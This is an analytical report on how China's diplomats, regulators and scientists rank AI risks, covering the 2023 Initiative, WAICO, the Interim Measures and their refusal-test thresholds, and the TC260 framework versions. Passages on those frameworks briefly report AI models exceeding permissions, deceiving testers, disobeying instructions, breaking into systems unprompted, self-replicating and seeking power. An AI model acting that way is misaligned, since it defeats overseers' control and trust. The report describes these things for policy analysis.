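# Which AI risks China's government and scientists put first

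## Who speaks for China on AI, and what does its government ask of other countries?

China and the United States build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. China's party and state bodies have published a good deal about AI's risks, but they emphasize different ones. The country's diplomats talk mostly about human control and unequal access to AI. Its internet regulator writes binding rules that focus largely on content and political security (the official term for protecting Communist Party rule, the political system and its ideology). Several of China's best-known computer scientists have signed warnings that advanced systems may deceive people and escape their control. Any claim about what "China" fears most from AI therefore depends on who is speaking, to what audience, and whether the text is binding.

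The main bodies divide the work roughly as follows.

| Body | Part in AI policy | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership (Xi Jinping and the Politburo) | Sets the general line | Speeches and study sessions, which signal |
| National People's Congress and State Council | Legislature and cabinet | Laws and regulations, which bind; white papers, which signal |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Presents China's position abroad | Initiatives and position papers, which signal |
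| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Lead regulator of the internet, data and AI | Rules for companies, which bind |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Works under the CAC's guidance | Technical standards and a non-binding list of AI risks |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence and counter-espionage | Public warnings, for instance about data leaks |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) and planning ministry (NDRC) | Promote AI across the economy | Industrial policy and development plans |
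| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry; tests models | Reports, evaluations, voluntary company commitments |
| Universities and state laboratories | Research and advice | Papers and proposals without legal force |

The division is loose in practice. In June 2026, a deputy head of the planning ministry answered reporters' questions about China's AI diplomacy (China Daily, 2026). A month later, the ministry and the CAC each issued texts for foreign readers.

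The Interim Measures of 2023, one of China's binding texts on AI, govern generative AI services that companies offer to the public. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, and neither is anything the foreign ministry addresses to other countries. China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

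The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (no accidents) and "security" (no threats to the state), and context does not always show which one an official means. In the bilingual text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) used *anquan* five times in one paragraph. He began with AI that stays controllable and ended with the "national security" concept that, in his view, some governments overstretch.

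The same word appears in the formula that shapes nearly every official text, "equal emphasis on development and security". Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, compared the two to the wings of a bird in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. The formula contains no rule for when the two conflict, so each ministry can favour its own side and still quote the formula accurately. Translation can also shift the balance. Xi used the Chinese formula in Shanghai, but the official English has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", without giving development equal weight.

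### The Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering focused on China's infrastructure lending to mostly developing countries. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023), China's ambassador to the United Nations (UN), then asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly. He listed it under agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the convention on biological weapons, although the Initiative does not mention such weapons.

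China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) consists of a preamble and eleven short paragraphs. It opens with a pledge to keep AI people-centred, then turns to sovereignty. It proposes that suppliers of AI obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This applies China's concern with political security to foreign policy, since the risk from AI here is that a government loses control over what its citizens read.

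The Chinese government wants countries to work together against the use of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. In the same passage, it asks all states, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI. The passage does not specify methods of misuse, such as pathogens, chemical agents or cyberattacks. It also does not include a request for any ban or limit on military AI.

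The paragraph on testing comes closest to what AI safety researchers worry about. It proposes assessing AI by risk level, with stricter management for riskier systems. It also calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, keep it traceable, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That last phrase appears in a list of engineering tasks, between accurate data and traceability. The document does not describe how people might lose control, or name a point at which developers should stop. Other paragraphs cover privacy and the theft of personal data, ethics review, the use of AI to guard against AI risks, and bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

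In two paragraphs, the government complains about who gets AI technology and who writes the rules, rather than describing a danger that AI creates. In one, it says all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It asks for open-source release and objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and to technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" (the usual Chinese diplomatic term for sanctions and export controls) that disrupt supply chains. In the other, it asks for a larger voice for developing countries and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In a separate paragraph, it asks for consensus with "full respect for differences in policies and practices", which protects China's own rules from outside correction.

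The drafters gave more paragraphs to risks from AI than to access, but their tone does not follow the same pattern. They wrote that they "oppose" something four times: twice about technology blocs and supply-chain barriers, once about interference in other states, and once about the theft of personal data. On human control and testing, they used the milder words "promote" and "improve".

### From the Action Plan to the Shanghai speech

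The emphasis moved further towards access in July 2025, when the World AI Conference released a follow-up to the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The first four of its thirteen points concern opportunity, innovation, industrial use and infrastructure, and safety is the tenth. The safety point is more detailed than anything in the Initiative. It covers timely risk assessment, a system for testing, shared information about threats, emergency response, and more research on making AI interpretable. Other points propose safety guidelines for open-source communities, and platforms for countries that would recognise each other's safety tests.

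These proposals had little concrete backing at the time. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) pointed out that the plan appeared under the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no public document named a body to carry it out. At a ministerial meeting alongside the conference, attended by more than thirty countries and international organisations, China's science minister named technological monopolies and the AI divide as major challenges. Risk prevention was on the agenda but received little space in the official account. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation at the 2025 conference, but gave few details.

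A year later Xi attended the conference in person for the first time. He built his speech around four questions: how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit while the divide widens. He answered with four "observations". The first was about openness and innovation, and included a call to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". The second was about risk, the third about respect for different civilisations, and the fourth about solidarity, the UN and help for poorer countries.

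In the second observation, the speaker asks governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI, meaning those that arise inside the systems and those that follow from their use. He also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Specialists paid most attention to a sentence near the end of the speech, an appeal to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the slightly more pointed Chinese original, the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must perfect these measures. The same sentence includes a call to judge the degree of regulation precisely, which can serve as a warning against regulating too much.

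| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A task for developers | Only "controllability", as a general aim | A goal for all countries |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | A call to forestall it |
| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | Misuse in general | Misuse in general |
| Military AI | Prudence, above all from major countries | Absent | Absent |
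| Restrictions by other states | Against blocs, monopolies and coercive measures | For fewer "technology barriers" | Against "overstretching" national security |
| International body | Talks within the UN on a new institution | Two new UN mechanisms | A new organisation in Shanghai |

Analysts disagree about how much to read into Xi's words on loss of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of comments collected by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI. At a closed Politburo session in January 2026, he had raised the same danger about future technologies in general. But "controllable" has long had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.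 Arcesati doubted that the leadership shares AI safety researchers' worry about systems whose goals diverge from their makers'. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a modest but real shift. Lu argued that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but that now the models are close to the frontier, China has to address concerns that other countries share if it wants to claim leadership.

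The official publicity is a reason for caution about how much weight to give the line about loss of control. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a long summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits that line but keeps the one about human control. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), the main report from the state news agency Xinhua, has neither line, only a general call for AI that is "secure and controllable". Editors have to cut something, but they evidently did not consider the sentence on loss of control the main message.

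The conference's closing document is better evidence of change because it is more specific. Four of the fifteen points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) are mainly about safety or misuse, compared with one of thirteen the year before. The chair warned that frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading companies to develop them prudently and deploy them with guardrails. The chair also called for defined limits on the authority of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. A month later Sun repeated the concern about attacks on infrastructure. He also presented the Interim Measures and the Framework to his foreign audience as proof that China takes security seriously, without distinguishing rules about content from rules about accidents.

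### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The largest practical result of the 2026 conference was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

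Its planned work is mostly technical and commercial. The main functions are common technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source software, and the broader objectives include safe and trustworthy AI, according to RCC, a body of communications authorities from post-Soviet states. The list does not include inspecting dangerous models. Xi also made pledges to developing countries for the next five years: 5,000 training places, AI application centres with six regional groupings including the African Union, and an AI-based weather warning system for thirty countries.

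WAICO also fits poorly with the Initiative, in which China had backed talks on an institution *within* the UN framework. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, places the new organisation outside the UN system. Chinese officials deny any rivalry and still call the UN the main channel. In the Action Plan, they had backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026) records that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. He added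 that every nation needs a seat at the table, which could equally be read as praise for WAICO or as a standard it has yet to meet.

### Weapons

The main diplomatic texts have not covered military AI since 2023, so China's position on it has to be found elsewhere. The best-known commitment came in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and US president Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It consists of one sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no definition of control and no means of verification. It also does not address AI used in early warning or in advice to commanders, where a faulty system could shape the decision even if a human formally makes it.

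A year later, China's State Council Information Office set out the government's position at length in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The white paper asks that humans bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", in accordance with international humanitarian law. The word "relevant" leaves room for argument about which systems count. The white paper also repeats China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and describes a highly centralised command with safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch.

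Here the government warns of "increasingly prominent" risks involving AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, apparently the first such warning in a document directly from the central government. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention any risks that AI adds. Concordia AI found these gaps instructive but suggests, as a mild explanation, that the drafters may have wanted to advertise a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. It also notes that other Chinese bodies have mentioned biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found only a "limited glimpse" of the reasons for the rapid growth of the nuclear forces that any promise of human control would cover.

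Alongside these warnings, the State Council Information Office objects to governments that restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation, and to the abuse of export controls.

### Export controls and the demand for access

That recurring complaint supports the main objection to China's AI diplomacy, that it serves China's interest in defeating American restrictions. According to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, Washington has widened its curbs on sales of advanced chips to China because it fears their military use and the loss of its technological lead. The US Commerce Department tightened them on 17 October 2023, a day before Xi announced the Initiative. On this view, the passages on blocs, monopolies and overstretched national security present a trade grievance as a concern for global fairness. Vaid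 (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, likewise presented the Shanghai speech as a challenge to US dominance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China went further in the DigiChina collection, describing WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI products. Schaefer sees the popularity of China's open-source models as a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on them.

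China's self-interest is hard to deny, but it does not invalidate the demand. Most countries have no frontier AI company, and their governments may worry more about being excluded from the technology than about an AI system escaping control. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argued that China's offers probably carry more weight with those governments than officials in Washington usually assume. No member state forced a vote on China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus. Schaefer noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies had gone rather poorly. Schaefer thought this offer more attractive than most, but wanted to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

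Costigan instead doubted whether China would honour its promises of diversity when they conflicted with its politics. Taiwan is building a language model on its own data and in traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and the Chinese government would probably not welcome that. China's own export policy may be a harder test. Arcesati mentioned media reports that the government might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, either out of concern about safety or to stop know-how from leaking. If it did, it would have to defend to WAICO's members the kind of national security restriction that Xi had asked them to oppose.

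Chinese diplomats who want the support of poorer states have good reason to emphasize access to AI, whatever their colleagues at home fear most. The duties the government puts on Chinese companies are a clearer guide to its priorities at home than diplomatic statements are.

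## What do China's binding rules on AI control?

China's binding rules on AI mostly control what AI services show the public. The main text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued it on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023), and it took effect that August. Later rules added duties on labelling, emotional companions and research ethics.

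### The Interim Measures

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. The Measures therefore apply in full to a weak public chatbot but not at all to a very capable model that a laboratory trains and uses only in-house.

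Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Later clauses address discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and accuracy.

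Article 7 requires providers training AI models to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 9 holds providers responsible as "producers" of online content, so a company is responsible for what its chatbot says roughly as a publisher is for an article.

When a provider finds unlawful output, Article 14 requires it to stop and remove the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If a user is using the service to break the law, the provider must act against the user, keep the records and report the violation.

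Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The word for "security" is again the ambiguous *anquan*, but the drafters took the test for which services are covered from earlier rules for online platforms. Officials worried about what large numbers of people on those platforms might read, believe and do together.

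### What the regulators gave up in 2023

The CAC had published a stricter version three months earlier, the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The two texts differ most on these points:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Within scope | Exempt unless the public gets the service |
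| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat by retraining within three months | Stop it, retrain with no set deadline, report it |
| User data | No profiling of users from what they type | No such ban |
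| Foreign services | No specific provision | Technical measures against those that break the rules |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | No separate fine; warnings, orders, suspension |

Most of the changes to the draft helped industry. No developer could guarantee that a language model's output was always true, so almost every provider would have broken the draft's accuracy rule. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final text was more lenient toward immature services and put more emphasis on innovation.

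The regulators gave companies more room to experiment but conceded much less on politics. Although they dropped a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", they added bans on content that harms the nation's image or social stability. They also added a duty for companies to report unlawful output and users who act unlawfully, which gave the state more information about what people do with the products.

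### A chatbot on its way to release

A company that wants to open a general chatbot to the public faces Article 17 of the Interim Measures, because people will ask it about news and politics. In practice, public-facing AI services must pass a government security review and register before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The Measures do not apply while only the company's own engineers use the chatbot.

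The company prepares for that review using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It succeeded TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, and kept its main figures. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, a heading that includes terrorism, obscenity and false information as well as subversion. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as theft of trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The political heading, core socialist values, therefore covers about a quarter of the list, or over half if discrimination is included.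 Nearly the whole list concerns content in a wider sense, because the company has to check for these problems in the model's training data and output.

The company starts with the training data. Before collecting from any source, it checks a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then inspects at least 4,000 items of the collected data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks a further sample of at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

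Next come the filter and the tests of the model itself:

| Tool or test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list for filtering | 10,000 terms | None |
| General question bank | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks; at least 1,000 drawn for a test | 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500; at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500; at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

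The keyword list and the refusal questions have to cover the seventeen political and discrimination risks but not the other fourteen. The general bank must have at least 50 questions on each of those seventeen risks and 20 on each of the others. The last test includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass it by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

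A chatbot can pass the general test even if it gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions. That tolerance is sensible for bias or factual errors, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers, but not for instructions on making a pathogen, where one accurate answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model that evades human control.

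The company sends its results to the local office of the CAC, which can run its own tests before the central office decides. After the launch, the company must provide a channel for complaints and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. If a user gets the chatbot to write a separatist leaflet, Article 14 requires the company to retrain the model and report the incident.

### Rules since 2025

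The labelling rules of September 2025 extend control from the chatbot to what people do with its output. AI-generated material must carry a hidden label in the file's data, and a visible one too if it could mislead people. Platforms that spread the material also have duties. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, Zou (2026), a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that the hidden labels help investigators trace fakes, but concedes that the tools for defeating these labels keep improving.

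Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, covers AI. It tasks the government with supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It sets no test that a company must pass. The same revision raised the maximum fines to 10 million yuan for network operators whose neglect of their security duties has especially serious results, and to 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible.

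Rules on AI companions regulate a product's behaviour in more detail. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final text, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 and which took effect in July. The rules apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's consent.

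As in 2023, the regulators softened the draft where companies would have struggled to comply. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, while the final rule requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The regulators made the rules on children stricter, replacing a single "minor mode" with several modes for different ages.

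A regulation issued in April 2026 covers research that the Interim Measures do not. The industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a further expert review. Each committee belongs to the organisation it oversees, although the organisation can send a review to an outside centre.

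China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have written drafts. The first, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The latest, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is a 13-page "basic law" that would leave details to later regulations. According to Concordia AI, two articles in state media that month argued against legislating now. One called conditions "not ripe", and the objection was that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Separate rules also suit the regulators, who took only three months to make their own 2023 draft rules binding and about four months for the companion rules.

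### Chen Yixin's six risks

Why do the rules put so much weight on content? Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave an unusually plain answer in September 2026 in an essay for the CAC's own magazine. A Chinese summary, Jinrongjie's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives his six risks in this order:

1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and in bulk.
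2. **Cyberattack.** Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI can find software flaws and link them into attacks at scale.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect Chinese data with AI, and Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign products. Popular open-source agents can also expose a user's device to remote control.
4. **Technology monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
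5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, companies may misuse personal information, and the law lags behind.
6. **Warfare.** AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

Loss of control is not one of the six, but the new version of the Framework, which the CAC released as guidance a day later, lists it as a core risk. Chen's list also reflects his ministry's work, which is counter-espionage and protecting the regime. A science minister would probably have written a different list. Only the fifth risk is mainly about faults in AI systems and gaps in the rules for them. The others come chiefly from what an enemy, a foreign government or a careless user does with the technology.

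Chen wrote the essay three years after the Interim Measures, so it cannot prove what their drafters intended, but it does fit the text they wrote. By Chen's figures, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. A chatbot with an audience that large looks like a very large publisher to a government that already treats online opinion as a matter of regime security.

However, the rules address a somewhat different threat from the one Chen describes. A foreign propaganda unit can use its own model, or a downloaded one, and has no reason to file an algorithm with the CAC. The question banks test whether a licensed Chinese chatbot gives ordinary users acceptable answers. They do much more to control what citizens read than to stop an enemy from flooding the internet with rumours. Labels help somewhat against fakes, but a determined forger will try to remove them.

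Chen's remedies would go beyond content. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), they include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster legislation on AI research, development, application and oversight. Rules on research could close the gap that Article 2 left open. But Chen does not want to slow the industry. In Cowhig's English version in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline.

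### Whom the rules protect

An obvious criticism is that these rules protect the Party from the public but give people little protection from the state. Article 4 bans speech against the political system in the same sentence as terrorism, and officials decide what counts. A chatbot could break the rules by accurately describing a protest if officials disliked the account. The Interim Measures, which the Ministry of Public Security issued with six other bodies, also don't cover police who use AI to watch people, because they apply only to services offered to the public.

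The reporting duties also help the state watch its citizens, because a company must keep records of a user's offence and pass them on. Chen warns about the misuse of personal data, but his own ministry's tasks include surveillance at home and abroad (Greitens, 2025). China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, but it lets them process data for their legal duties, and they need not inform people when that would interfere with those duties. The Nanjing scholars would go further and prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance", with separate articles to constrain the state's own use of AI. Their wording would still allow surveillance that another law permits.

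Chinese officials and state media defend the rules as a condition of stable growth. *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), a commentary in the Party newspaper People's Daily, compares AI to a fast horse that needs reins, and warns against both having no regulation and having too much. It argues that AI has no consciousness, so whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how and for what. That view naturally leads to regulating users and content before worrying about a system that acts against its makers.

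Zou makes a more practical case. Criminals use cloned faces and voices for fraud, and nobody could trust what they see if there were no controls, but companies could not develop useful assistants if there were nothing but controls. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges that using or publishing a person's recognisable digital likeness without consent infringes that person's rights. It added that an AI provider is liable if it ignores a victim's notice about defamatory output. The European Union and more than thirty American states also have rules on deepfakes. Zou's case is a good defence of labels and of remedies for fraud victims, but it does not justify a ban on criticism of the political system, because such a ban protects no identifiable victim.

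One reason for hope is that the CAC could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks to its pre-launch assessment without waiting for a new law. It can already demand that assessment, ask how a company trained its model, order corrections and suspend a service. Few governments have had such powers over chatbots for as long. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a roadmap for Chinese standards. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for AI agents, including one on security testing, although its research concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

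Besides new questions, testers would need people who can judge dangerous scientific answers and a pass mark far stricter than 90%. They would also need access to models before public release, because a model can already help its developers with cyberattacks or escape their control by then. Article 2 excludes models from the Interim Measures at that stage.

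## How does the Chinese state rank loss of control and catastrophic misuse?

The Chinese state discusses the largest dangers of AI mainly in the Framework, which is not legally binding. In the first version, published in 2024, TC260 listed loss of control last among the risks. In the third, released in September 2026, loss of control appears in every main part of the list. However, TC260 still calls innovation the first priority, and officials have so far let Chinese companies publish some of their strongest models for anyone to download.

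### Three versions of one list

TC260 now sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks lie in the model, its data and the computers it runs on. Application risks arise when people use the technology badly or maliciously. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, culture and ethics. If a medical chatbot invents a dose, its tendency to invent things is an inherent risk, a hospital's reliance on it is an application risk, and a generation of doctors who no longer learn the doses is a derivative risk. The 2024 version had only the first two groups and put ethical effects under application risks.

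TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable "in the future" last, after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. It describes AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. But its remedies for this group of risks hardly match that scenario. They are filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and infrastructure.

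They were more practical about weapons. Under "real-world risks", they warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise a person needs to design or make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They asked developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training and to trace what customers use their systems for. They also proposed registering the most capable systems, but did not say how capable a system would have to be.

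The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then gathers resources and seeks power. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, and Sheehan and Singer noted that the suggested remedies included circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

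The same revision introduced five risk grades, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. The drafters now warned that extremists could get dangerous knowledge about weapons from models that look up outside documents. They also worried that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". They proposed only to assess more closely how flaws spread from such models, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

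Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in an article on the CAC's website (China Daily, 2025). The regulator published the article, so Wang's praise is partly publicity, but it shows that the regulator wanted readers to notice the change.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats misbehaving models as a present problem. The inherent risks it lists include models that exceed their permissions, deceive their testers or disobey instructions, and it mentions reported cases. It devotes a section of the application risks and a nine-page appendix to agents. Another section covers cyberattacks, including those in which an agent breaks into another system on its own initiative to complete a legitimate task. Escape from human control comes up again as a derivative risk.

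The preface also warns of signs that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and urges vigilance about whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The governing principles now call for studying agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risk. This is a weak commitment, but the 2024 principles did not mention catastrophe at all. They called for timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the current principles add risks to human survival.

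| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last item, under ethics | A governing principle | In all three groups of risks |
| Catastrophic misuse | Lower barriers to making weapons | Weapons knowledge reaching extremists | Shared norms on catastrophic risk; more on cyberattack |
| Models that others build on | Flaws pass to later models | Criminals can train malicious versions | Safeguards can be removed, with no way to fix every copy |
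| Grading | Proposed in general terms | Five grades, three factors | The same three factors |

Xi's speech of July 2026 clearly influenced the new text. TC260 presents the text as part of the effort to answer his four questions and repeats his list of remedies. But the Framework included the principle of preventing loss of control ten months before Xi spoke of it in Shanghai, which suggests that the idea started with technical experts and reached the leadership later.

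Counting mentions of "loss of control" can exaggerate the concern, because the drafters use the phrase for several different things. In 2024 it could mean an ordinary system failure after an outside attack. In 2025 they applied it to weapons knowledge spreading beyond the authorities' control, and in 2026 to a single faulty robot in a warehouse. Only some passages are about AI that people can no longer correct or stop. The 2026 text also has about six pages on application risks and only about two on derivative risks, the category that includes AI escaping human control.

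TC260 has kept two older priorities. In 2024 it listed "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" among its principles, and in 2026 it still calls innovation the first priority (第一要务), with the prevention of risk as the starting point and goal. Both versions also list foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips, software and tools. TC260 classes them as *inherent* risks, along with faulty chips and insecure software. The label *anquan* is broad enough to cover a foreign government's trade policy, even though that is plainly not a property of the technology.

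### Why CAICT gives loss of control a low rank

The Framework does not rank its risks. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, proposed a ranking in a November 2025 report. According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Severe risks that already occur in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are common but do limited damage. Loss of control gets "medium-low" priority. CAICT accepts that it would do very severe harm, but considers it unlikely soon and the technology behind it immature.

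The ranking makes sense for an agency with a limited budget, because regulators can write a usable rule about data leaks today, whereas a rule for a system nobody has built would rest on guesses. But low likelihood alone does not justify low priority. If leaks cost 1 million yuan each and happened a hundred times a year, the expected yearly loss would be 100 million yuan. The expected yearly loss from a catastrophe that would cost 10 trillion yuan and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would be 1 billion yuan. These figures are invented, but they show that the comparison depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. A regulator also can't learn from a first catastrophe the way it learns from a first leak. CAICT seems to recognise this, since it asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

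CAICT's testing has followed a similar order. Alongside the report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium, and found that non-experts could obtain working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Its general safety benchmark included models' "appeal for power" in April 2024, but the first update of 2025 had results only for hallucination, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Concordia AI was surprised that the November report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed these dangers.

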